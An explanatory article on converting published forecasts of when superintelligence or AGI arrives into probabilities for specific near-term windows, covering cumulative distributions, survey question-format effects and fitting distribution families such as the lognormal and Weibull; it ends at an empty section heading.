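# Converting forecasts of when superintelligence arrives into probabilities for the next few years

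## Forecast distributions and window probabilities

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Researchers, forecasting groups and commentators have published many estimates of when it will arrive. The estimate is usually a median, the year by which the forecaster thinks ASI is as likely as not to have arrived. Some forecasters also give probabilities for a few other dates, and a few give a full probability distribution.

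People who have to act on a forecast often need the probability that superintelligence arrives within a certain period. For example, a ministry that takes three years to set up a regulator wants to know how likely it is that superintelligence comes first. A median forecast of 2035 doesn't give that probability, and estimating it from the median takes some guesswork as well as arithmetic.

From here on, the examples use an invented forecast, called the reference forecast. On 1 January 2027, an imaginary forecaster gives superintelligence a 25% chance of arriving within 4 years, 50% within 8 and 75% within 16. Real forecasts also take this form. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

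The reference forecast gives exact probabilities for some periods. For example, the chance of arrival between the end of year 4 and the end of year 8 is 50% minus 25%, or 25%. The forecast doesn't give an exact chance for year 1, because the forecaster put 25% on the first four years together without saying how it divides among them. An even split would give 6.25% to each year. Someone who thinks that several research problems remain unsolved might put 1% on year 1 and most of the rest on year 4, and someone who thinks a breakthrough is imminent might do the reverse. Both would be consistent with the three stated numbers, which only limit the chance for year 1 to between 0 and 25%. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about the shape of the curve.

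### Terms

The *cumulative distribution*, F(t), is the probability that superintelligence arrives within t years of the forecast date. For the reference forecast, F(4) = 0.25, F(8) = 0.50 and F(16) = 0.75. F never falls as t grows, since anything that arrives within four years also arrives within eight.

The *density* is the slope of F, in probability per year. Three points on F give only average densities, which are 6.25 percentage points a year over each of the first two four-year periods and about 3.1 points a year from year 8 to year 16.

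A *percentile* of a forecast is the date by which, according to the forecaster, superintelligence has a given probability of arriving. In the reference forecast, the 25th percentile is 1 January 2031, the 50th (the *median*) is 1 January 2035, and the 75th is 1 January 2043.

The *mode* is the date at which the density is highest or, for a forecaster who works in whole years, the most likely year. The reference forecast does not determine a mode. If its density rises to one peak and then falls, the peak must lie in the first eight years, because the average density is the same in years 1–4 as in years 5–8, so the density cannot rise or fall throughout that period. The three points do not narrow the range further.

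The *hazard* is the probability that superintelligence arrives in the next year, given that it has not arrived yet. The reference forecast assigns 25% to its first four years and 25% to the next four, so the average density is the same in both periods. If the hazard were constant within each period, it would be 6.9% per year in the first and 9.6% in the second. It is higher in the second because only 75% of the probability is left by then, and 25 points are a larger share of that.

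The *never share* is the probability that the event does not happen, or does not happen before the end of the question's range. The reference forecast leaves 25% beyond year 16, and the never share could be any part of that, from none to all. F(4) is 25% whatever the never share is, provided the forecaster allowed for "never" when stating the percentages. If the forecaster instead assumed that superintelligence arrives eventually, and separately thinks there is a 10% chance that it never does, F(4) is 0.9 × 25%, or 22.5%.

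### Two formulas

The *window probability* is the chance that arrival falls between date a and date b. As seen from the forecast date it is

F(b) − F(a)

Once date a has passed without arrival, the forecaster can strike out everything before it. What remains has to add up to 100% again, so the chance becomes

(F(b) − F(a)) / (1 − F(a))

As of 1 January 2027, the reference forecast gives a 25% chance that superintelligence arrives between the start of 2031 and the start of 2035. If it has not arrived by the start of 2031, the chance for the same four years is 0.25 / 0.75, or 33%. The chance that it arrives in the eight years from 2035 to 2043 is 25% as of 2027, and 50% if it has not arrived by the start of 2035.

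These increases come from ruling out the years that have passed without superintelligence, and hold only if the forecaster has learned nothing else in the meantime. By 2031, a real forecaster would have seen four more years of AI development and might well want to revise the distribution itself, which is a separate step.

Unconditional probabilities for windows that do not overlap can be added, so 25% for 2031–2035 and 25% for 2035–2043 give 50% for 2031–2043. The conditional probabilities for the same two windows, 33% and 50%, cannot be added because the first assumes no arrival by 2031 and the second assumes no arrival by 2035. If superintelligence has not arrived by 2031, the probability that it arrives by 2043 is 0.50 / 0.75, or 67%.

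### Superintelligence and weaker milestones

The probability for any window depends on which milestone the forecaster was forecasting. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, contains one of the more exact definitions of superintelligence. It defines an ASI as a system that exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group also forecasts a weaker milestone, Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The practical test for TED-AI is a thought experiment about whether the system could fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States if it were placed in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare.

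"AGI" has no fixed place on this scale. The AI Futures Project mostly avoids the term, but when it publishes AGI dates, it generally means TED-AI. Alexander's definition sets the threshold at 90% of knowledge-work jobs and does not require the system to match the top experts.

A forecast for one of these weaker milestones still carries some information about superintelligence. Any system that far exceeds the best humans also matches them, so superintelligence cannot arrive before TED-AI does. It follows that a forecaster's probability for superintelligence by a given date cannot be higher than the same forecaster's probability for TED-AI by that date:

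F_ASI(t) ≤ F_TED-AI(t), for every t

A forecaster who gives TED-AI a 27% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 can consistently give superintelligence at most a 27% chance of arriving by then. How much lower the probability for superintelligence should be depends on the delay between the two, which could be months or many years.

The limit applies only within one person's views, so one forecaster's AGI probabilities don't limit another's probabilities for superintelligence. It also applies only to F, not to windows that start later. Suppose the reference forecast were about AGI, and superintelligence always followed exactly four years after it. Superintelligence would then have a 25% chance of arriving in years 9 to 12. AGI has only a 25% chance of arriving in the whole of years 9 to 16, so its chance for years 9 to 12 is almost certainly lower than superintelligence's.

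### Kokotajlo's curve by presidential term

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has published his probability curve for TED-AI. In 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord worked out what that curve implies for each US presidential term. The curve peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030. The 10th percentile falls in 2027, and Ord places the 90th after 2050.

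The second column below holds Ord's figures. The other two are calculations from them, using the formulas above.

| Presidential term | Chance of arrival in the term | Chance of arrival by its end | Chance in the term if it begins without arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% | (already running) |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 63% | 49% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 76% | 35% |
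| Later | 24% | | |

The mode is a poor guide to the near term here. Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, yet he thinks it 73% likely that the technology will not exist by the end of that year. A person who hears only the mode may well plan as if it probably will. The curve is right-skewed, meaning that its tail towards late dates is longer than its tail towards early ones, and the peak of such a curve typically comes well before the median.

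Whether 2028 is the "most likely" time depends on whether the forecast is divided into years or presidential terms. The same forecast can have 2028 as its most likely year and 2029–2033 as its most likely term, even though 2028 falls in the current term. The next term gets 35% and the current one 28%, mainly because the next term lasts four years, while the current one had roughly three left in early 2026. Both come to about 9 points per year.

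The median also doesn't determine the probability for the current term. It places half of the probability before some point in 2030, but the share within the current term could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 50%. Kokotajlo's 28% depends on how wide his curve is on the early side, and another forecaster with the same median and a narrower curve could give 5%. Ord's own objection to the median is that almost everyone would hear "4 years" as something like 3 to 5 years, while Kokotajlo puts about 10% on the first year and another 10% on dates more than 25 years away.

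For the shortest window, it is better to use a number the forecaster stated directly. In the December 2025 post, Kokotajlo gave about 9% for arrival by the end of 2026. If that belongs to the curve Ord used, then 2027 and 2028 together get about 19% (28% minus 9%). If 2026 passes without arrival, their combined probability rises to 19 / 91, or 21%. Both figures are calculated from rounded inputs, so a difference of a point or two is not meaningful. Kokotajlo also gave about 6% to no AGI by 2050, which would put his 90th percentile before 2050, whereas Ord has it after. This mismatch leaves the late tail uncertain by a few points but hardly affects the next few years.

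### When a mode and a median get swapped

*AI 2027* shows how easily a mode can be mistaken for a median. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the phase in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still writing the scenario. The team kept the story in 2027 because that was still his mode and because changing it would have been annoying. Other team members, including Alexander, had later medians, and Alexander suggested that readers treat the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

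Many readers took 2027 as the prediction anyway. When the group published longer timelines at the end of 2025, several newspapers reported the change as the difference between the old mode and the new results. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project calls this comparison wrong but acknowledges that it had not reported its new mode or its old medians very prominently. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 in April 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026. If "2028" means the middle of that year, as it does in the group's own charts, the median moved by about two and a half years. Measuring from the 2027 mode instead gives a change of about three and a half years.

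A forecast's mode can also move by a year when the probabilities barely change. Kokotajlo's mode for TED-AI went from 2027 to 2028 while his probability of arrival by the end of 2027 only went from 25% to 23%, if a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog later in 2026 copied the figures correctly. This can easily happen when the curve has a fairly flat top, because a small adjustment can make a different year the most likely.

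Kokotajlo's curve, as Ord read it, no longer represents the AI Futures Project's view. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from April, moved the TED-AI medians about a year and a half earlier. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) stated explicitly that the group's forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no allowance for governments slowing it down. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The largest single reason was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate.

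That last forecast is already a window probability, so it doesn't have to be derived from a median, but it needs two adjustments to become a probability of superintelligence. The first is for its assumption about slowdowns. For example, a reader who assumes a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to push TED-AI past 2027 would multiply by 0.8, which turns 35–65% into 28–52%. The second is for the milestone. The percentages are for AI that matches top experts, so they are only upper limits on the probability of superintelligence before 2028.

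## What forecasters are asked and what they answer

The reference forecast pairs three probabilities with three dates. An interviewer could have obtained it by naming 25%, 50% and 75% and asking how many years go with each, which survey researchers call the *fixed-probabilities* format. In the *fixed-years* format, the interviewer would have named 4, 8 and 16 years and asked for the probability of arrival within each. A forecasting website might have asked the forecaster to draw a whole curve. Or it might have asked a yes/no question with a deadline, such as "Will superintelligence arrive before 1 January 2031?", and the forecaster would have entered 25%.

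The format of the question can change forecasters' probabilities for the next ten years by a factor of two. It would make no difference if forecasters were perfectly consistent, because all their answers would lie on one curve.

### Asking for years and asking for probabilities

The best evidence comes from an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. It covered 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the results. In one question, AI Impacts asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption and ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines. HLMI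 is a lower bar than superintelligence, since machines that beat human workers by a narrow margin would count.

A random half of the respondents got the fixed-probabilities format and gave the number of years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The other half gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Because the assignment was random, a large difference between the halves must come from the questions rather than the respondents.

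Some respondents answered a similar question about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than humans. The fixed years for this question were 10, 20 and 50. The last differs from HLMI's 40 because of a mistake in an earlier survey, which the researchers kept so that they could compare results over time.

The survey team fitted a gamma distribution curve to each person's three answers. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) published the original answers, before fitting. The table gives the median answer to each question, with the 15th to 85th percentile range in brackets.

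| Question | HLMI (all tasks) | FAOL (all occupations) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 (2 to 20) | 40 (10 to 100) |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 (7 to 50) | 70 (20 to 200) |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 (15 to 100) | 100 (35 to 500) |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% (0 to 50%) | 0% (0 to 10%) |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% (4 to 75%) | 2% (0 to 30%) |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% (10 to 95%) | not asked |
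| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% (0 to 60%) |

The median respondent asked to name years put a 10% chance of HLMI at 5 years and a 50% chance at 20. The median respondent asked to name probabilities gave only a 30% chance at 20 years, and reached 10% at 10 years and 50% at 40, twice as long in each case. Grace and colleagues found the same ratio in the fitted curves, which reach 50% at 17 years in one format and at 34 in the other.

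The gap also appears for nearer milestones. For the job of retail salesperson, the median respondent naming probabilities gave a 50% chance that machines could do it by 2043. Adamczewski points out that about 85% of respondents naming years put the 50% point at 2043 or earlier, and most put it much earlier.

Earlier surveys found the same effect. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, observed a format effect in every prediction question of their 2016 survey and in the pilot studies. In a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found that the fixed-probabilities format made timelines 57% shorter. Of the respondent demographics and survey features they tested, only the format significantly predicted the length of a respondent's timeline.

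### Why short windows suffer most

Neither question format covered the next two or three years. The lowest probability offered was 10% and the earliest date was ten years away, so estimates for anything nearer have to be interpolated. The next table compares the two sets of HLMI medians at four dates. Asterisks mark figures calculated by joining the stated points with straight lines, starting from 0% on the day of the survey.

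| Years from October 2023 | Respondents naming years | Respondents naming probabilities | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 5%* | 2.0 |
| 10 | 23%* | 10% | 2.3 |
| 20 | 50% | 30% | 1.7 |
| 40 | 77%* | 50% | 1.5 |

The disagreement is largest, in relative terms, in the first ten years, and the 5-year ratio may well be too low. Someone who gives HLMI a 10% chance within ten years probably puts more of that probability on years 6 to 10 than on years 1 to 5, which would make the 5% in the first row too high.

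This happens because stretching a forecast over more years reduces its earliest probabilities by the largest proportion, as the reference forecast shows. Suppose a change of format doubled all its dates, giving 25% within 8 years and 50% within 16. The chance within 16 years would fall from 75% to 50%, a loss of a third. The chance within 4 years would fall from 25% to whatever the original forecast gave for its first 2 years. That is 12.5%, a loss of half, if the forecaster spread the probability evenly, and could be 5% or less if the forecaster expected a slow start.

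Respondents also disagree with each other by much more than a factor of two. Among those who named years, the time until a 10% chance of HLMI ranged from 2 years at the 15th percentile to 20 years at the 85th. A larger sample or a good average can partly deal with this disagreement, but not with the format effect, which pushes a whole group in one direction.

### Which format to believe

Nobody knows which format gives more accurate answers. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues noted that forecasting research had already documented the difference without giving clear guidance on which format to prefer, so they averaged the two. In their preprint on the later survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) again said they did not know, and gave both equal weight. The HLMI answers can't be scored yet because HLMI hasn't arrived. The survey also asked about 39 narrower tasks in both formats, and scoring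 those answers as AI systems achieve the tasks could eventually show which format does better, though perhaps only for tasks of that kind.

Equal weighting is a reasonable convention rather than a measurement. It averages 10% and 23% to about 17% for the ten years after the survey, a figure that neither group's median supports. It seems better to do the calculation with each figure separately and see whether the decision changes.

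Grace and colleagues also raise a more pessimistic reading, that even the average answer to either version may be a poor guide if a seemingly unimportant change to the question moves the answers this much. They cite a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risks from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw example odds for other unlikely events. AI researchers may be less easily swayed, but the probability for a single year is often small, and people are worst at judging differences between small probabilities, such as 1% and 0.01%.

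Some respondents misread the question. Grace and colleagues threw out 555 answers, from 206 participants, in which the probability of a milestone fell as the years went by, which a cumulative probability cannot do. They removed another 117 in which the probabilities added up to 100%, from people who had given falling probabilities in other answers. These people were probably dividing 100% among the periods, giving window probabilities instead of cumulative ones.

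The filters removed only a small share of the 17,793 answers they checked, but they would have missed anyone who always divided the 100% in rising order. An answer of 10%, 30% and 60% might then mean cumulative probabilities of 10%, 40% and 100%. The first number is the same on both readings, so this mistake makes the later probabilities too low but doesn't affect the probability for the first ten years.

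The median answer for FAOL within ten years was 0%, which taken literally means it cannot happen. Some people who type 0% surely mean "well under 1%", but the data don't show which ones. The mean answer was 6%, because a minority gave much higher numbers.

### Tasks and occupations

The wording of the milestone changed the answers more than the question format did. Respondents asked for years gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance within 5 years and full automation of labor (FAOL) a 10% chance within 40. Respondents asked for probabilities gave HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years and FAOL a 2% chance. Yet an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task (HLMI) should be able to do every occupation (FAOL), or be close to it.

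Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap, but they suggest some possible reasons. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue undisrupted. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made them think of obstacles to automation. Some may also have taken "automation of labour" to mean that employers would actually replace people, although the instructions said otherwise.

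For a decision that depends on the next ten years, one milestone gets a 10% chance and the other gets a median answer of zero. Someone who wants a probability of superintelligence can't choose between them by asking which sounds closer to it, because superintelligence as defined here would presumably pass both tests, robotics aside. The answers also date from late 2023, and AI has changed a great deal since then, so they are better evidence of how questions shape forecasts than of what researchers believe now.

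### Curves and deadlines on Metaculus

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, instead shows forecasters a bell-shaped curve over a range of dates for a question such as "When will humans land on Mars?" They drag a slider to change the curve's shape, and can add up to four bell curves and give each a weight. Forecasters score better the more probability their final curve gives to the date the event happens.

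Probability curves collect far more than three points from each forecaster and can express beliefs that three percentiles would blur. A forecaster who sees a 10% chance that superintelligence is imminent, and otherwise expects it to take decades, can combine a narrow curve over the next two years, weighted at 10%, with a wide curve much later. With a single curve, though, the probability for the coming year is the area under its left-hand end. The forecaster may have been thinking about the middle of the curve and never considered how large that area was.

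Every such question has a first and a last date. According to Metaculus's documentation, forecasters must put all their probability inside this range if its end is closed, but can leave some outside if it is open. A question with an open end can also resolve as "later than the last date", as one about the first flight of a SpaceX Super Heavy booster did when 29 March 2022 passed without a launch.

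Whether a question's date range is open or closed at the end can change the near-term probability. Suppose the range ends on 1 January 2043. If the end is open, the reference forecaster puts 25% beyond it, and the chance of arrival within 4 years stays at 25%. If it is closed, the forecaster has to fit 100% into 16 years. Scaling everything up in proportion raises the 4-year chance to 0.25 / 0.75, or 33%, although the forecaster's opinion hasn't changed. A reader who takes a short-term probability from a published curve should therefore check how much probability lies beyond the last date, and whether forecasters could put any there at all. Any probability beyond that date, like the reference forecast's last 25%, combines "later" and "never".

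Yes/no questions avoid most of this. The answer to "Will it happen before 1 January 2029?" is F at that date, with no curve to fit. Metaculus accepts only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%, so a person who thinks the chance is 1 in 100,000 has to enter 1 in 1,000. The site can also group questions with different deadlines on one page, and subtracting the answer for the earlier deadline from the answer for the later one should give the probability of arrival between them. But its documentation treats the questions in a group as independent, and forecasters needn't answer all of them. If different people answer, the group could show 12% for arrival before 2029 and 11% for arrival before 2030, which would make the chance of arrival in 2029 minus 1%.

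Like the fixed-years format, a deadline question also gives a date and asks for a probability. If the effect in the AI Impacts surveys carries over, deadline questions will tend to produce lower near-term probabilities than questions that ask for a median and a 10th percentile.

### Forecasts that set "never" aside

In the AI Impacts survey, respondents who saw more than a 10% chance that HLMI will never arrive had no year to enter for a 90% chance of its arrival. Some typed "never" or "infinity", which Grace and colleagues recorded as 100 million years. That explains why the mean answer for the 90% date is about 457,000 years when the median is 50 years. If these entries account for nearly all of that mean, about 1 respondent in 200 made one (457,000 divided by 100 million). It is hard to believe that so few saw more than a 10% chance of HLMI never arriving, and some doubters may have typed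 a large number because the question seemed to require one.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and members of the public. It asks two questions to allow for the possibility that AGI never arrives. In the survey reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which ran from 20 April to 11 May, panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expect this agreement, assuming that it happens.

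AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote to the same post describes a stricter test, comparing the system with top human performance. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it arrives, the experts put the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

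So 2050 is a conditional median. The institute's own heading says that experts have a median forecast of AGI "by 2050" and leaves the condition to the text below. Multiplying puts "never" and "after 2100" back in:

0.8 × 25% = 20% by 2039

0.8 × 50% = 40% by 2050

0.8 × 75% = 60% by 2065

The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional one reaches 62.5%, which linear interpolation between the last two points puts at around 2057 or 2058.

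These products are approximate, because the median of a group's products need not equal the product of its medians. Here is an invented panel of three:

| | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Product: chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| Ben | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Carla | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 30% |

The two medians match the real panel's, but the median chance by 2050 is 30% rather than 40%. If the answers in the second column had been 50% for Ana, 60% for Ben and 20% for Carla, the two medians would be unchanged but the median chance by 2050 would be 47.5%. An exact figure requires multiplying each panellist's two answers before taking the median. The error disappears when the people surest that AGI will come also expect it soonest, because the same person is then in the middle of every column. That seems a plausible pattern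 for a real panel, so 40% is probably not far off.

### What the panel gives for 2030

The June post has one forecast for 2030, about METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by then some model will succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028. This milestone is much easier to reach than AGI, and the post gives no probability of AGI by 2030.

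An earlier round asked about 2030 more directly. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, then estimated what share of the panel would pick each scenario as the best match for the world in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of this scenario by 2030. After readers pointed out that this misdescribed the question, the institute corrected its report and its post, *Introducing LEAP*.

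The share of votes an expert expects a scenario to receive can be far from the probability they give it of winning. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and the rest something slower answers 23%, but gives the rapid scenario no chance of winning. An expert who sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid", and otherwise expects no votes for it, also answers 23%.

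The experts' conditional forecast of 20% by 2039 implies a chance of at most 20% by 2030, under the same condition. If the 20% were spread evenly from the survey date to the end of 2039, about 7% would fall before the end of 2030. If the yearly chance started low and rose, less would. The panel's test also adds a delay, because a system that met the definition in late 2030 would count only once most panellists agreed that it had.

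## Fitting a distribution family to a few stated points

The reference forecast puts 25% on its first four years but doesn't specify how much of that falls in year 1. Analysts usually estimate this by choosing a distribution family, a formula for a curve with a few adjustable numbers called parameters. They set the parameters so that the curve passes through or near the stated points, and can then calculate a probability for any window, including one the forecaster never considered.

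The formula then determines all the probabilities before the first stated point. Engineers use the same formulas for product lifetimes, and *What are the basic lifetime distribution models used for non-repairable populations?*, a page in the handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives two reasons for choosing one. Sometimes there is a physical reason to expect failures to follow a particular formula, and other times the formula has only fitted past failure data well. There are no data on past arrivals of superintelligence, so a forecaster can justify a formula only by explaining why the way superintelligence comes about would make the waiting time follow that curve.

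### Six families

The *normal* distribution has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ:

F(t) = Φ((t − μ) / σ)

Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. The formula suits a waiting time that is the sum of many independent delays, none of which dominates. Adamczewski mentions sums of this kind as the sort of theoretical reason that could justify overriding an expert's exact answers. But the normal is symmetric, while the reference forecast has its 25th percentile 4 years before the median and its 75th percentile 8 years after. A compromise puts the quartiles 6 years either side of the median, which makes σ 8.9 years. (This and all later figures for the reference forecast are calculations.)

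That curve also puts 18% of its probability before 1 January 2027, and superintelligence had not arrived by then. Cutting off that 18% and scaling up the rest makes the curve usable, but it no longer fits the stated points, giving 17% within 4 years and 39% within 8. A curve fitted with the cut taken into account can match 25% at 4 years and 75% at 16. Its peak lies almost 11 years before the forecast date, so only the right-hand slope of the bell is left. This refitted curve gives 6.6% for the first year, compared with 3.9% for the curve that was cut after fitting.

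The *exponential* has one parameter, the rate r:

F(t) = 1 − e^(−rt)

A constant hazard gives an exponential distribution. This suits a forecaster who thinks that one missing idea could turn up on any day, and is no more likely to do so after ten years of searching than after one. A rate of 0.087 per year puts the median at 8 years. The 75th percentile of an exponential is always twice the median, which here matches the stated 16 years, but the 25th percentile is 3.3 years instead of the stated 4.

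The *Weibull* adds a shape parameter k to a scale s:

F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/s)^k)

With k = 1 the Weibull is the exponential, and with k above 1 the hazard rises over time. The Weibull arises when many attempts run in parallel and the first to succeed ends the wait, which is one way to picture competing laboratories and research programmes. A Weibull with k = 1.134 and s = 12.0 years matches the two outer quartiles of the reference forecast and has a median of 8.7 years.

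The *gamma* is easiest to write as a density:

f(t) is proportional to t^(k−1) e^(−t/s)

A gamma distribution with a whole-number shape k describes the waiting time for k breakthroughs that must happen in sequence, each with the same constant hazard. Matching the outer quartiles takes k = 1.22 and a scale s of 9.5 years, with a median of 8.6 years. Since 1.22 is not a whole number, the breakthrough interpretation does not apply to this fit. A forecaster who believed that two breakthroughs were needed, and kept the median at 8 years, would have quartiles at 4.6 and 12.8 years, a narrower range than the reference forecast's, and only a 1.9% chance of arrival in year 1. The two-breakthrough model therefore conflicts with the stated points, so an analyst who fits a gamma to them anyway cannot use that model to justify the choice.

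The *lognormal* is a normal distribution for the logarithm of the waiting time, with median m:

F(t) = Φ((ln t − ln m) / σ)

The lognormal family suits a waiting time that is the product of many independent factors, because logarithms turn products into sums. An example is the amount of research remaining divided by the speed of research, where each is itself uncertain by some factor. Under a lognormal, the wait is as likely to be less than half the median as more than twice the median. The same is true of the reference forecast, whose quartiles are half and double its median, so a lognormal with σ = 1.028 fits the median and both quartiles exactly.

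So does the *log-logistic*:

F(t) = 1 / (1 + (m/t)^b)

The odds of arrival by time t are (t/m)^b, where m is the median arrival time. With m = 8 years and b = 1.585, each doubling of the time multiplies the odds by 3, so they are 1 to 27 at one year, 1 to 9 at two, 1 to 3 at four, even at eight and 3 to 1 at sixteen. One way to derive this formula is to start with a Weibull distribution and suppose that the forecaster doesn't know how fast the process runs (technically, that the unknown rate has an exponential distribution), which is a fair description of someone who doesn't know how hard the problem is.

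In the LessWrong thread *What's a good probability distribution family to use for AGI timelines?*, one commenter called the lognormal a good first guess but said its tails are too small at both ends, and listed the log-logistic as one alternative. Another suggested a mixture of lognormals. The first commenter also guessed that even the best forecast built from causal factors would score only one or two bits better than a simple formula.

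### The first three years

The table gives the chance of arrival within each period. The last two columns show how closely each curve matches the forecaster's stated points.

| Family | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years (stated: 25%) | 8 years (stated: 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 2.2% | 8.9% | 17.0% | 25% | 50% |
| Log-logistic | 3.6% | 10.0% | 17.4% | 25% | 50% |
| Normal, past removed | 3.9% | 8.1% | 12.6% | 17% | 39% |
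| Gamma | 5.5% | 12.0% | 18.6% | 25% | 47% |
| Weibull | 5.8% | 12.3% | 18.7% | 25% | 47% |
| Exponential | 8.3% | 15.9% | 22.9% | 29% | 50% |

The highest probability for the first year is almost four times the lowest. By year 3, the four families that pass through 25% at year 4 are within two percentage points of each other, because they must all reach the same value a year later. The other two remain further from this group because, at year 4, the normal is below 25% and the exponential is above it.

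No stated point constrains the curves before year 4, and they fall towards zero at different rates as the window shortens. Halving a short window roughly halves the probability under the exponential, slightly more than halves it under the Weibull and the gamma, and cuts it to about a third under the log-logistic. The lognormal has no fixed factor. Its probability is divided by 2.8 going from 4 years to 2, by 4.1 from 2 years to 1, and by 6.2 from 1 year to six months. The disagreement therefore grows as the window gets shorter, so the stated points help even less in estimating a probability for the next six months than for the next year.

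The exponential is the hardest of the six families to defend here. It doesn't match the stated 25%, and it assumes that no remaining step needs a minimum amount of time. The cut normal misses the 25% by more. The other four families give probabilities from 2.2% to 5.8% for year 1.

The gap can be larger than fourfold. The LessWrong commenter's list also includes the Fréchet distribution, which describes the largest of many random quantities. It would suit someone who thinks superintelligence will arrive only when the last of many obstacles is overcome, any of which could take very long. The Weibull suits someone who thinks it will arrive as soon as one of many attempts succeeds. Matched to the same outer quartiles, the Fréchet gives 0.1% for the first year, 4.8% for the first two and 14.6% for the first three. Two people could therefore agree on the 25% and 75% points and still differ by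 a factor of more than forty about the coming year, because one is thinking of alternative routes and the other of necessary steps.

All these formulas also climb to 100%, which assumes that superintelligence eventually arrives. Suppose the reference forecaster gives a 20% chance that it never arrives. The curve for the remaining 80% must then reach 31%, 62.5% and 94% at the three dates, to give 25%, 50% and 75% after multiplying by 0.8. A Weibull matched to the outer points now gives 51% at 8 years, much closer to the stated 50% than before. The chance for year 1 drops from 5.8% to about 4%, although the total by the first date is still 25%.

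### Missing some of the points

A two-parameter family can generally match two of three stated points, so the analyst has to choose which one to miss, or miss all three slightly. With a Weibull, matching the reference forecast at 4 and 8 years gives 4.8% for the first year, but also 81% by year 16, where the forecaster said 75%. Matching at 4 and 16 years gives the 5.8% first-year figure in the table. Matching at 8 and 16 years makes k exactly 1, which reduces the Weibull to the exponential and gives 8.3%. These first-year probabilities, all from one family, span most of the range that the table shows between families. For a short window, it seems best to match the earliest stated point and accept an error at the latest one.

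Survey researchers have usually let a formula make this decision. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the research team fitted a gamma to each respondent's three answers by *least squares*, which means choosing the parameters that minimise

Σ (p − q)²

where p is a probability in the respondent's answers, q is the curve's probability for the same date and the sum runs over the three points. A rule of this kind, which scores how badly a curve misses, is called a *loss function*. Applied to the Weibull and the reference forecast, least squares gives 26%, 48% and 76% at the three dates, and a little over 6% for the first year.

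Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, applied the same method to answers from people attending three AI conferences in 2018, and published both the original medians and the results after fitting. The nearest of their five milestones was AI that can collectively do half of the tasks people are paid to do. The median respondent gave this a 10% chance of happening within 5 years, whereas the fitted and combined curve reaches 10% at 3.4 years. For the four harder milestones, the time to reach 10% changed by 12% or less. These shifts combine the effects of fitting and of combining respondents, so they can't be attributed to the gamma alone, but the largest is at the earliest date, where the curves in the table also differ most.

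### Adamczewski's reanalysis

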